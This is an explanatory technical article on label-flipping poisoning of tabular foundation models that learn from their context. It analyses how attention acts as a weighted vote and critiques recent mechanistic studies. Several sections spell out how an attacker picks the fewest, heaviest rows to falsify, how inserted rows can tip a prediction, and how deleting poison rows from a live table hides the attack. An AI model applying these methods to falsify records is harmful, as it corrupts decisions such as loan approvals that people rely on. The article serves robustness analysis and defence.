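# Flipping the labels of the most-attended rows: how a few wrong labels overturn the predictions of models that learn from their context

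## How a model that learns from its context lets labelled rows vote

Label flipping is an attack on a machine-learning model in which someone falsifies only the labels, the answers recorded in its data. For example, an attacker might record a defaulted loan as repaid but leave the applicant's income and debts unchanged. Researchers have studied this attack for more than a decade on models that learn by training. It works somewhat differently on a newer kind of model that takes labelled examples as input when it makes a prediction, and in which a few of those examples can largely determine the result.

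Training usually adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit past cases, after which the model no longer needs those cases. With in-context learning, the model instead receives the past cases along with the new one and makes a prediction in a single pass, without changing its parameters. The labelled rows it receives are the *context*, and the unlabelled row is the *query row*.

Suppose a lender has records of six finished loans, and a new applicant has an income of 40 and existing debts of 10 (both in thousands).

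| Row | Income | Debts | Outcome | Squared distance from the new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 10 | repaid | 1 |
| B | 40 | 12 | defaulted | 4 |
| C | 39 | 12 | defaulted | 5 |
| D | 43 | 10 | repaid | 9 |
| E | 40 | 6 | repaid | 16 |
| F | 47 | 10 | repaid | 49 |

The last column adds the squared difference in income to the squared difference in debts, so a low number means a similar applicant.

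### Counting neighbours and weighting them

The simplest way to predict from such a table is k-nearest-neighbour voting, which gives one vote to each of the k most similar rows and predicts the majority label. With k = 1, only row A votes, and the prediction is "repaid". With k = 3, rows B and C outvote A, and the prediction is "defaulted". With k = 5, it is "repaid" again, by three votes to two. The prediction from the same six loans therefore depends heavily on the choice of k.

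Part of the trouble is the hard cut-off. A row just inside it counts in full and a row just outside counts for nothing. Weighted voting gives every row a weight w between zero and one, with the weights summing to one. If y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, the prediction is

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

which is simply the share of the vote that falls on "repaid". Above one half, "repaid" wins.

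The weights have to come from somewhere. In Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression, named after two statisticians who each published it in 1964, they come from a kernel K, a function that is large for similar rows and small for dissimilar ones. Row i gets

wᵢ = K(x, xᵢ) / [K(x, x₁) + … + K(x, xₙ)]

where x stands for the features of the query row and xᵢ for those of context row i. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K = exp(−distance²/2σ²), whose bandwidth σ controls how fast the weight falls off with distance. The k-nearest-neighbour vote fits the same formula, as Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, point out: its kernel equals one for the k nearest rows and zero for all others.

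With σ = 1, row A gets 72.6 per cent of the vote on the new loan, B gets 16.2, C gets 9.8 and D gets 1.3. Rows E and F get almost none. "Repaid" wins with 74 per cent, almost all of it from row A. Changing A's outcome to "defaulted" cuts the share for "repaid" to about 1 per cent. The same change to row F would make no visible difference.

### Attention as a weighted average

Attention is the core operation of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and the tabular models described below. It starts from a query vector and a set of stored items, each with a *key*, for comparison with the query, and a *value*, which is the content to retrieve. The operation computes a score sᵢ for each key and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

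wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)]

Attention outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. When the values are the labels, this sum is the same weighted vote. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the match is exact for any kernel that is always positive, because softmax attention gives the Nadaraya-Watson weights when the score is the logarithm of the kernel.

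The temperature, T, plays the same role as the bandwidth. With negative squared distance as the score, T = 2 reproduces the loan weights given above. At T = 0.5, row A has 99.7 per cent of the weight, so the method in effect looks up the single nearest neighbour. At T = 1,000, every row has between 16 and 17 per cent, and the share for "repaid" is 66 per cent, close to the unweighted share of four loans in six.

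A trained network does not need a temperature set by hand, since larger scores have the same effect as a lower T. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with three keys, one of them identical to the query. The identical key gets about two-thirds of the weight. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises this to 99.995 per cent. So even a perfect match dominates the vote only if its score is far enough above the others.

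Attention differs from kernel regression in how it measures similarity, which matters a lot for anyone trying to guess which rows most influence a prediction. A Gaussian kernel uses the plain distance between feature values. Attention typically compares the query with each row through a matrix of learned parameters, so its measure of similarity depends on the labels as well as the features, as Craig and Tibshirani (2025) stress in *Supervised learning pays attention*. Two applicants with very different incomes may count as near neighbours if income does not predict repayment.

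Craig and Tibshirani also consider a simpler form of attention with no learned matrix, which scores two rows by their inner product. In this case, the two schemes give identical weights if all the row vectors have the same length and the temperature equals σ². If the lengths differ, the attention weights depend on them too, and rows with long vectors can dominate.

Miftachov and colleagues refitted a tabular model called TabICL so that its last step was an explicit kernel vote, and ran it on a diabetes dataset. For each of 154 test patients, they compared the five nearest neighbours in the model's learned representation with the five nearest by raw feature values. By their measure, the learned neighbourhoods were 61 per cent tighter on blood glucose and 35 per cent tighter on body mass index, both established risk factors, and 47 per cent looser on skin thickness. Voting with the learned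 neighbours classified 75.3 per cent of the patients correctly, against 68.8 per cent with the raw ones. The difference is ten patients, so it is weak evidence about accuracy, but the change in which patients count as neighbours is large. An analyst who scans a spreadsheet for the rows that look most like the query may well miss the ones the model treats as most similar.

### Models built to take in a whole table

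A tabular foundation model applies in-context learning to tables. Its developers train it once, mostly on very many synthetic tables, and it then makes predictions on new tables without further training. TabPFN, the first such model, appeared in 2022 and could handle about 1,000 rows. Later versions raised that to 10,000 and then 50,000, and TabICL, built for larger data, handles up to 500,000. Mitra, from 2025, is trained on a mixture of several kinds of synthetic data.

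Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, divides the processing in current versions of TabPFN and TabICL into roughly three steps. The model first converts each row into a vector, which includes the label if the row is a context row. The vectors then pass through a stack of attention blocks, in which every row attends to the context rows. Finally, the *readout* turns the result into a predicted label. TabPFN's readout is literally a weighted vote over the context labels, while TabICL's passes the query row's vector through a small neural network, so "voting" is at best an approximation for TabICL. Because the labels are already part of the vectors before the readout, a label can affect the prediction through more than its own vote.

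Language models do something similar when a prompt contains worked examples. Given ten film reviews labelled positive or negative and an eleventh with no label, a language model can label the eleventh without any change to its parameters. The ten labelled reviews are the context and the eleventh is the query.

### Falsifying the labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a model's training data by inserting or modifying samples. Label flipping is a simple form that falsifies only the labels, whereas backdoor poisoning also plants a trigger pattern in the features. In a context, *poison rows* are existing rows whose labels the attacker has falsified, or new rows the attacker has inserted with false labels. The rest are *genuine rows*.

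An attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy (an *untargeted* attack) or to change the prediction for particular cases and, ideally, nothing else (a *targeted* attack). Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call untargeted attacks "indiscriminate" poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field.

Experiments on tabular foundation models have tried both untargeted and targeted attacks. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues used an untargeted attack on network traffic records. They relabelled a fraction of the malicious rows in the context as benign and measured accuracy on untouched test rows. The attack in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš and colleagues, 2026) is also untargeted, but flips only the labels of the rows that lie closest, on average, to their neighbours in the context. Alparslan instead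 picks a single query row and places exact copies of it, with the wrong label, in the context.

NIST warns that an attacker who flips labels to degrade a whole model may have to falsify a large percentage of the data, and that the damage then tends to show up in the routine accuracy figures. An attacker who controls the labels and wants to change only one prediction can do so with several false rows. NIST is describing trained models, but the weighted vote suggests that the same holds for a context, because only the rows with substantial weight on a query affect its prediction. The attacker does have to know the query row's features before the model predicts, which is less of an obstacle if the attacker is the one submitting the application.

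Alparslan assumes an attacker who can write to the source of the context, and who needs neither access to the model nor knowledge of its parameters. In the lender's case, that could be a clerk who enters the outcomes of finished loans and has also applied for a loan. Anyone who can alter the software that assembles the context could carry out the attack just as well. The model cannot check whether a loan in its context was really repaid, so it treats a false outcome like any other.

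### Live and frozen contexts

NIST and Cinà et al. both describe poisoning as something that happens during training. That description was reasonable when labelled data entered a model only through training, but it doesn't quite fit a model that receives labelled data together with the query. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. As Alparslan reads it, the Act treats training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and input data as data from which a system produces an output. A context isn't used to fit parameters, but it supplies the observations from which the model infers. Alparslan leaves the legal question to lawyers.

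To affect a trained model, an attacker must get a false row into the data before the training run, and organisations typically compile, check and version those data first. A *frozen* context, which the operator fixes once and reuses for every prediction, limits the attacker in the same way, because the false row must be in place before the operator fixes the context. With a *live* context, the model draws its rows at prediction time from a table that people are still writing to. A false row then takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can wait to write it until they know the target.

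The attacker can also clean up by deleting the poison row from the live table, which restores the model's normal behaviour. Deleting a row from a training set has no such effect on a model that has already trained on it. The decision that the poison row produced still stands, and unless someone logged the context, nobody can reproduce that decision from the query row and the output alone.

A model that retrains every hour comes close to having a live context, so the two cases are not fully distinct. Still, Alparslan lists three ways of running tabular foundation models, already on offer or under study, that form the context at prediction time. The model can run as a function inside a database and take its rows directly from a table. A software agent can assemble the context in response to a plain-language request. Or a retrieval step can select each query row's nearest neighbours from a pool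 too big to use whole. In all three, the context is live if people or programs keep writing to the underlying data.

Retrieval is certain to select an exact copy of the query row, even one with a false label. The copy is then weighed against fewer genuine rows than it would be in the full table. But those rows are also the most similar to the query, so they may counter the false label more strongly. Alparslan leaves open which effect is larger.

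## Finding out which rows a prediction rests on

To tell which false labels could overturn a prediction, an analyst first needs to know which context rows the model relied on. If the model simply takes a weighted vote of the rows' labels, the voting weights show this directly. But models with nearly the same accuracy differ in whether they predict this way.

### A vote by design

The rows behind a prediction are easiest to find in the classification version of TabPFN-3, released in May 2026. Earlier versions of TabPFN used a small neural network to turn the query row's final vector into class scores. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report from the developer, Prior Labs, describes a readout that replaces this network with one more attention step. The query row's vector is the query, the context rows' vectors are the keys, and the context labels are the values.

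The labels enter as one-hot vectors, which have a one in the position of the row's class and zeros elsewhere. A defaulted loan could be (1, 0) and a repaid one (0, 1). The predicted share of each class is then

p = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ wₕᵢ yᵢ, with wₕᵢ = exp(qₕ·kₕᵢ/√D) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·kₕⱼ/√D)

where yᵢ is the one-hot label of context row i. H is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step with their own learned parameters. In head h, the query row has the query vector qₕ and context row i has the key vector kₕᵢ, each with D entries.

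Every head applies its attention weights to the same labels, so a row's weight in the vote is its average weight over the heads. In a model with two heads, a row that gets 90 per cent of the attention in one and 10 per cent in the other has half the vote. Adding up the weights of the rows in each class gives that class's share of the vote, and the shares give the margin. The model then takes the logarithm of the shares, which does not change which class wins.

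Alparslan's description of TabPFN's readout as literally a vote therefore fits this version. By default, however, the software runs several estimators on differently transformed copies of the table and combines their predictions, so the analyst has to read a separate set of weights for each estimator. More importantly, the row vectors already contain the labels, so the keys, and hence the weights, can depend on the labels.

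### Recovering a vote from inside a model

TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2 have no such readout. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule, or *surrogate*, that reproduces each model's predictions from its internal values. They used 49 classification datasets with 150 to 2,000 rows each and usually gave the models 80 per cent of the rows as context.

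TabPFNv2 has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. At each layer, the researchers averaged the attention weights from the query row to the context rows over the six heads, then used them to take a weighted vote of the context labels. Through layer 8, this vote bears little relation to the model's output. At layer 9, the vote's class probabilities have a mean correlation of 0.89 with the model's. The correlation is highest on binary tasks (0.93) and lowest on tasks with ten classes (0.80).

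A correlation doesn't prove that the attention weights produce the prediction, so Biloš and colleagues also changed the weights. They gave every context row the same weight at layer 9 and left the rest of the network unchanged. On ten datasets, accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488. For comparison, always guessing the most common class scores about 0.50 on the full benchmark.

We would expect this result from a voting model, because the largest class wins any vote in which all rows count equally. But the collapse is not conclusive either, because disabling the small feed-forward network in any one layer lowered accuracy to about 0.42 on the same panel. The attention at layer 9 is necessary for the prediction, but so are other parts of the network.

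Averaging these weights over the heads is more reliable than reading a single head, which can be misleading. On one medical dataset, one head's vote had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's output, while another's had a correlation of −0.62. No single head accounts for the whole vote, since removing the most important head at layer 9 lowered accuracy by only 3.9 percentage points on average.

Distance between raw feature values explained only 22 per cent of the variation in the layer-9 weights, averaged over the datasets, compared with 48 per cent for distance between the vectors the model had computed by layer 8. An analyst therefore needs access to the model's internal values, which can take extra work. Mitra's attention function, for example, does not output its weights, so the researchers had to add code to recompute them.

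In the first released version of Mitra, the best match is also a vote at layer 9, again with a mean correlation of 0.89. In version 1.1, the best layer for reading the vote is the last one, so a model update can change which layer an analyst should read.

### Four tests of a surrogate

Biloš and colleagues call a surrogate faithful if it passes four tests:

1. Its class probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more.
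2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its predicted labels agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 or more.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. This matters because in one of the datasets 93 per cent of the rows belong to a single class, so two rules that had learned nothing could still agree on almost every row.

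The researchers count the vote as passing on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2. They say Mitra's vote falls short because its accuracy averages 81.5 per cent, 4.5 points below the model's own 86.0. But the average gap for TabPFNv2 is slightly larger, at 5.0 points (80.4 against 85.4 per cent). TabPFNv2's vote passes because of the datasets with few classes, where the gap is about two points. Averaged over all datasets, neither vote meets the second test.

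The evidence on the fourth test is also weaker than the test requires. For TabPFNv2, the reported result is the collapse when the attention weights at layer 9 are made equal. That intervention removes the part named in the rule, but the test is to keep that part and neutralise the others. The result shows that the model needs this attention step, but not that the step is enough to produce the prediction.

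How often the vote agrees with TabPFNv2 varies by dataset, so an analyst should check it on their own data before relying on it. In a separate run on six of the larger datasets, the vote matched TabPFNv2's predicted class for nearly every query row in a customer dataset, but for only about 73 to 75 per cent in a steel plate faults dataset.

The vote's percentages may be wrong even when its predicted class is right. The gap between confidence and accuracy averages 20 points for the vote and 4 points for TabPFNv2 itself. A ten-point margin in the recovered vote may therefore correspond to a much larger or smaller margin in the model's output.

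### A model that compares class averages

TabICLv2 is about as accurate as the other two, but its attention weights are far less informative. Biloš and colleagues took the layer with the sharpest attention on each dataset and used its weights for a vote. That vote was right 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for the model itself.

A much better rule averages the final-layer vectors of all context rows in each class and gives the query row the class with the nearest average. It reaches 85.4 per cent. Equalising the attention weights in the first or last layer of the model's main stack causes a loss of about two points at most, but equalising them in all twelve layers causes a loss of 29 points. A list of the most-attended rows in any one layer is therefore of little use for finding out which rows a TabICLv2 prediction rests on.

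The researchers also applied each rule to the other models' internal values. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with each rule applied at the layer the researchers chose for it.

| Model | Model itself | Attention vote | Five nearest neighbours | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4 | 47.0 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Mitra | 86.0 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 |

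For TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, the wrong rule does 30 to 40 points worse than the right one, so the two models organise their information differently. The contrast is much weaker for Mitra, where the best and worst rules are less than five points apart.

The table also shows why it is hard to tell how many rows a TabICLv2 prediction rests on. Two rules that use different numbers of rows match the model's predictions almost equally well. Choosing the class with the nearest average gives the same prediction on 92 per cent of query rows, and a vote of the five nearest neighbours in the final layer does so on 94 per cent. This is probably because each class forms a tight cluster, so a query row's nearest neighbours usually belong to the class with the nearest average.

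Flipping labels affects the two rules very differently. Under the class-average rule, removing a row with vector z from a class of n rows with average μ shifts the average by (μ − z)/(n − 1). In a class of 200 rows, one flipped label therefore moves the average by only 1/199 of the distance between that row and the average. Under the five-neighbour rule, three flipped labels are enough to overturn any prediction between two classes. Both calculations assume that the vectors stay the same when a label changes, but they may shift because they include the labels.

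So a surrogate can predict a model's output on clean data very well and still poorly predict how that output changes when labels change.

### How concentrated the weights are

The attention weights are informative for TabPFNv2, and Biloš and colleagues report that at layer 9 they are concentrated on a handful of context rows, with a mean maximum weight of 0.925. If one context row's label typically had 92.5 per cent of the weight in a prediction, falsifying that label would overturn almost any prediction.

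But they also report a mean entropy of 1.756 for the same layer, and the two numbers do not fit together. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

entropy = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ)

It is zero when one row has all the weight and ln n when n rows share it equally. Suppose there are 1,000 context rows and one of them holds 0.925. The entropy is then highest if the other 999 rows share the remaining 0.075 equally, which gives

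−0.925 ln 0.925 − 0.075 ln(0.075/999) ≈ 0.07 + 0.71 = 0.78

For 1,600 rows, the largest context in the benchmark, the entropy limit is 0.82. Averaging over many query rows doesn't explain the difference, because the limit is a concave function of the maximum weight. If the maximum weight averages 0.925, the average entropy still cannot exceed 0.82. The unit doesn't explain the difference either, since measuring entropy in bits would raise the limit only to about 1.2.

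The two averages must therefore measure different things. Biloš and colleagues do not explain how they took the maximum. It may be the largest weight anywhere in a dataset, across all query rows and heads, while the entropy is an average over them. In that case, 0.925 would be an extreme weight rather than a typical one.

The entropy is the better guide to the typical case. An even split among e^1.756 ≈ 5.8 rows would give an entropy of 1.756. With that entropy and 1,000 context rows, the largest single weight could be anywhere from 17 to about 82 per cent. An attacker would probably have to falsify several labels at the low end, while one would be enough at the high end.

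Another measure of concentration is the *effective number of rows*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals n when n rows share the weight equally and one when a single row has all of it. For the new loan in the first section, it is 1 / (0.726² + 0.162² + 0.098² + 0.013²) ≈ 1.8, although the context contains six loans. The effective number never exceeds e raised to the entropy, so weights with an entropy of 1.756 have an effective number of at most 5.8.

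This number should be calculated after averaging the weights over the heads. A row with 92.5 per cent of the attention in one head holds only about 15 per cent of the vote if the other five heads give it none. If the heads attend to different rows, the vote is more spread out than the attention in any one head.

The regression version of TabPFNv2, which predicts numbers instead of classes, spreads its attention more widely. At layer 9, its maximum weight is about 0.26 and its entropy is about 3.8, the same as for an even split among some 45 rows. These figures are compatible because one row can receive a large share of the attention while the rest is spread over many others.

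The evidence supports the claim that a typical TabPFNv2 classification depends heavily on a few rows, but it does not show that a single row usually decides the outcome.

### Why a weight is only a first estimate

Suppose the analyst has the exact weights of a vote, as in TabPFN-3. Falsifying a row's label shifts the vote by that row's weight only if the other weights stay the same.

Let S be the share of the vote behind the winning class, and let row j belong to that class. If an attacker changes row j's label to another class, S changes by

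−wⱼ + Σᵢ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)

where w and w′ are the weights before and after the change, and the sum runs over the other rows of the winning class. Reading the weights on clean data gives only the first term.

The second term can decide the outcome. Suppose the winning class has 65 per cent of the weight and the other class has 35, with row j supplying 20 of the 65. If the weights stay fixed, flipping row j's label changes the split to 45 to 55 and overturns the prediction. But if the model halves row j's weight because its new label differs from those of similar rows, and the other rows gain the freed weight in proportion, the split is 50.6 to 49.4 and the prediction stays the same. The weights could equally shift in the attacker's favour.

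A model has *joint label processing* if changing one context label also changes how much the other labels count. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) tested for this in *The Standardization Trap*. They give the example of predicting a house price from nearby sales. One method weights each sale by the features of the house alone. Another discounts an unusually high price unless neighbouring houses also sold for a lot, so one sale price changes the weight of another.

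Their test starts from a prediction's sensitivity to a label, the rate at which the prediction changes as the label changes. In a vote with fixed weights, this sensitivity is the weight of that label's row. The researchers then took second derivatives, which measure how the sensitivity to one label changes when another label changes. These are zero when the weights are fixed, so a non-zero value would seem to prove that the weights are not fixed.

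This doesn't quite work, because the software rescales the labels to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the network receives them. Derivatives also reflect how the network would respond to labels that it never receives in practice. Suppose a network computes

g(y) = b + a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ + q(y₁² + … + yₙ² − r²)

where r² is the sum of squares that the rescaled labels always have. The last term is then zero for every possible input, so the predictions come from fixed weights a₁ to aₙ. But the second derivative with respect to each label is 2q, which can be arbitrarily large. This is the "standardization trap" of the title.

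Nguyen and colleagues correct for it in three steps:

1. They consider only small label changes that keep the mean and, very nearly, the spread the same.
2. They subtract the part of the second derivatives that is equal in all of these directions, since that is all a fixed-weight predictor can produce.
3. They remove everything that could come from transforming each label separately, for instance by damping extreme values, and adding up the results.

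Whatever remains can only come from processing labels jointly, but a remainder of zero would not prove that no joint processing occurs. As a check, the researchers ran the procedure on an artificial fixed-weight function. The size of its second derivatives was 38.7 after the first step and zero, up to rounding error, after the second.

They then tested five public models (TabICLv2, TabPFN-3, TabPFN-2.6, TabDPT and Google's TabFM) on one synthetic and three real datasets, with 256 context rows each. All five processed labels jointly on every dataset. On average, 63 per cent of what remained after the second step could come only from interaction between labels. The average was lowest for TabDPT, at 40 per cent, and highest for TabPFN-2.6, at 73 per cent.

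The interaction seems to come from training. On two of the datasets, the researchers compared the trained models with copies with random parameters. The share was at least 29 per cent for every query row in the trained models and at most 3.4 per cent in the random copies.

The interaction also arises mainly through the attention scores, from which the model computes its attention weights. When the researchers calculated the derivatives without the labels' effect on these scores, the interaction shrank by 85 per cent on average. This matters because an analyst would read the attention weights to find out which rows a prediction rests on.

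One explanation is that the models use the labels to infer the kind of task, so changing one label would alter the inferred task and therefore the weight of every row. But Nguyen and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish this from other explanations, such as the models reweighting the query row's neighbours according to their labels.

Writing a model's last step as an explicit vote does not remove the problem. The refitted TabICL of Miftachov and colleagues, for example, compares vectors that the model has already computed from the features and labels together.

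The percentages above are shares of second derivatives, so they don't measure how far the fixed-weight approximation's predictions are off. In a separate experiment with 64 context rows, the researchers generated 300 alternative sets of labels for the same rows by redrawing the noise. They fitted a fixed-weight formula to the predictions of four of the models on 210 of these sets and tested it on the other 90. The formula explained a median of 72 per cent of the variation in the predictions. When they shuffled the labels among the rows instead of redrawing the noise, the figure fell to 48 per cent. The same method perfectly recovered the predictions of a predictor that really had fixed weights.

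Treating the weights as fixed is thus a useful approximation when labels vary normally, and a worse one when the labels no longer fit the features. Deliberately falsified labels may be closer to the second case, but the experiment did not include them. It also used only regression tasks, and the regression version of TabPFN-3 does not have the voting readout. The results are good evidence that weights can shift when a label changes, but they do not show how much the weights in a TabPFN-3 classification shift when someone flips a label.

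An analyst can test directly whether a prediction depends on a row's label by flipping that label in a copy of the context, running the model again and comparing the predictions. Biloš and colleagues measured about one second per prediction for TabPFNv2 on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, flipping each of 1,000 labels in turn for a single query row would take about 17 minutes, and flipping only the twenty labels with the most attention weight would take 20 seconds. The analyst can therefore use the weights to choose which labels to flip first. Testing some random low-weight rows is also worthwhile, because with joint label processing a row can also affect the prediction by changing the weights of others.

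## Calculating how few flipped labels overturn a prediction

An analyst who has the voting weights behind a prediction can calculate its *flip number*, the smallest number of context labels an attacker must flip to overturn it. The calculation is exact if the weights stay the same when labels change. In tabular foundation models the weights can shift, so the calculated number is only an estimate and can be too high.

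Take a prediction that rests on these ten rows:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Label | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | + | − |

### Half the margin

If a positive label counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, the weighted sum of the labels is

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

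The sign of the score gives the prediction, and the score's absolute value is the margin M. Here the positive rows have 0.81 of the weight and the negative rows have 0.19, so the model predicts "positive" with a margin of 0.62.

Flipping a positive row of weight w moves w from the positive side to the negative side, which lowers the score by 2w. The attack therefore succeeds once the total weight of the flipped rows exceeds M/2, or 0.31 in the example. Flipping row 1 alone is enough, since it changes the score from 0.62 to −0.18. An attacker who cannot change row 1's label needs three flips, because rows 2 and 4 have a combined weight of only 0.28, while rows 2, 4 and 5 have a combined weight of 0.35.

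In general, the attacker needs the fewest flips by starting with the heaviest row of the winning class and working downwards. Flipping a row of the losing class only increases the margin, so leaving such rows out never hurts the attacker. Among the rows of the winning class, no m rows have more total weight than the m heaviest, so if those don't exceed M/2, every other set of m flips fails too. The flip number is therefore the smallest m for which the m heaviest rows of the winning class have a total weight above M/2. For a vote with fixed weights, this number is also a certificate, as any smaller number of flips leaves the prediction unchanged.

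If 1,000 rows share the weight equally and the margin is again 0.62, then 810 rows are positive and 190 are negative. After 310 flips the vote is tied at 500 each, so the attacker needs 311. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding formula for k-nearest-neighbour voting. If the winner leads the runner-up by g votes, the attacker must change g/2 votes, rounded up, when ties go to the runner-up, or (g + 1)/2, rounded up, when ties go to the winner. With g = 620, that gives 310 or 311.

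### Several classes

With more than two classes, the attacker can also gain from rows outside the winning class. Let a be the winning class and b a rival, with shares S_a and S_b. Relabelling a row of weight w as b narrows the gap S_a − S_b by 2w if the row belonged to a, and by w if it belonged to a third class. Because these gains add up, the analyst can find the fewest flips that put b ahead of a by sorting the rows by gain and taking the largest gains until their sum exceeds the gap. The analyst repeats this for every rival class, and the smallest result is the flip number.

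Checking only the runner-up is not enough when the weights are unequal. Suppose a lender's model chooses among three outcomes:

- "Repaid" has 40 rows with a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.40 in total.
- "Defaulted" has a single row with a weight of 0.33.
- "Repaid late" has 27 rows with a weight of 0.01 each, or 0.27 in total.

The attacker needs four flips to put "defaulted" ahead by relabelling repaid loans, because each flip narrows the gap of 0.07 by 0.02. But relabelling the one defaulted loan as "repaid late" gives "repaid late" 0.60 of the weight, so a single flip overturns the prediction. If all rows had equal weight, flipping a row of a third class would never work better than flipping a row of the winning class, which narrows the gap twice as much.

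Here the flip number counts any change of prediction as a success. An attacker who wants one particular class to win may need more flips, because that class must overtake all the others, not just the current winner.

### One prediction or many

Finding the best labels to flip for a single query row takes little more than sorting a list. Overturning many predictions at once is much harder to plan, because the row with the most weight for one query may have none for another, and a flip that overturns one prediction may reinforce another.

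Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, study this problem for unweighted nearest-neighbour voting between two classes. They aim to make as many predictions wrong as possible with m flips. Their algorithm splits the table at random into clusters so that most rows share a cluster with their nearest neighbours. It tries every set of flips within each cluster, then works out how best to divide the m flips among the clusters. On average, the number of wrong predictions falls short of the maximum by at most a chosen fraction of the number of rows. The running time grows linearly with the number of rows but doubly exponentially with the number of features, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

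Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough flips to overturn either of two predictions alone may not have enough to overturn both. A low flip number for many individual queries therefore does not mean that a few flips would ruin the model's overall accuracy.

### What the effective number of rows leaves out

The squared weights in the ten-row example add up to 0.2268, so the effective number of rows is 1/0.2268, or about 4.4. This number is a poor measure of vulnerability because it doesn't account for the margin or the labels. If all ten rows were positive, it would still be about 4.4, but the margin would be 1 and the attacker would need two flips instead of one.

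The discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose one row labelled "defaulted" has a weight of 0.45, and 550 rows labelled "repaid" have 0.001 each. The effective number is only 4.9, yet overturning "repaid" takes 51 flips. The heavy row already supports "defaulted", so the attacker gains nothing by flipping it and has to flip light rows instead. In the opposite case, if 1,001 rows have equal weight and their labels split 501 to 500, the effective number is 1,001 and one flip is enough.

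Combined with the margin, the effective number does give a lower limit for a vote between two classes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any m rows together hold at most √(m/n_eff) of the weight, where n_eff is the effective number. As the attacker needs more than M/2,

flip number > M² × n_eff / 4

For the 1,000 equal rows, this guarantees that overturning the prediction takes at least 97 flips; the true number is 311. For the ten rows, it guarantees only one. If the effective number and the margin are both large, a few flips can't overturn the prediction. If the effective number is small, the analyst has to check which rows have large weights and what their labels are.

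### Random errors and chosen ones

Real tables contain honest mistakes, and a model that copes well with them may look safe from label flipping. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Each row's expected contribution to the score then shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p, and the score as a whole has

mean = (1 − 2p) × M
variance = 4p(1 − p) × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) = 4p(1 − p) / n_eff

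The effective number is the right measure here because it determines how far random errors scatter the score around its mean. The table shows the probability that random errors overturn the prediction in the two contexts with a margin of 0.62.

| Context | 10% of labels wrong on average | 35% of labels wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rows, unequal weights | 9.5% | 34% |
| 1,000 rows, equal weights | practically zero | less than one in a million |

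In the ten-row context, the probability that random errors overturn the prediction is close to the chance that row 1 is among them. In the larger context, 350 random wrong labels leave the prediction intact almost every time, although 311 are enough if an attacker chooses them. Random errors hit both classes. On average, about 283 of them fall on positive rows and 67 on negative rows, and those on negative rows cancel part of the damage. An attacker flips only positive rows and, if the weights are unequal, picks the heavy ones, which random errors mostly miss.

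In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN on synthetic data with 6,000 rows, two useful features and 14 random ones. They flipped up to 35 per cent of the labels at random and found no drop in ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive test row above a randomly chosen negative one.

The formulas predict this for a vote with many effective rows. Errors multiply all expected scores by the same factor, 0.3 at an error rate of 35 per cent, so the ranking of the scores does not change. The experiment therefore suggests that scattered clerical errors in a bank's loan records may do little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a clerk falsifies the three records most similar to their own application.

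The result raises a question about how few rows TabPFN relies on. The attention entropy that Biloš and colleagues measured in TabPFNv2 corresponds to at most 5.8 effective rows in a typical prediction. If a vote had fixed weights and so few effective rows, 35 per cent random label errors would lower even a perfect ROC-AUC to roughly 0.85. Perhaps the vote is more spread out when the weights are averaged over the attention heads, or the model spreads its weights when labels conflict. Hu and Ghelichi measured attention to features rather than to rows, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

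### Adding a false row

An attacker who can add rows but not edit them faces a different condition. Let A be the share of the vote that the wrong label already has, and let the new row take a share t of the new total. If the other rows shrink in proportion, the wrong label ends up with A(1 − t) + t. This exceeds one half when

t > (1 − 2A) / (2 − 2A)

If no existing row supports the wrong label (A = 0), the new row needs more than half the vote. In the ten-row example A is 0.19, so the new row needs more than 38 per cent. If A is 0.45, about 9 per cent is enough. Several inserted rows can reach the threshold together.

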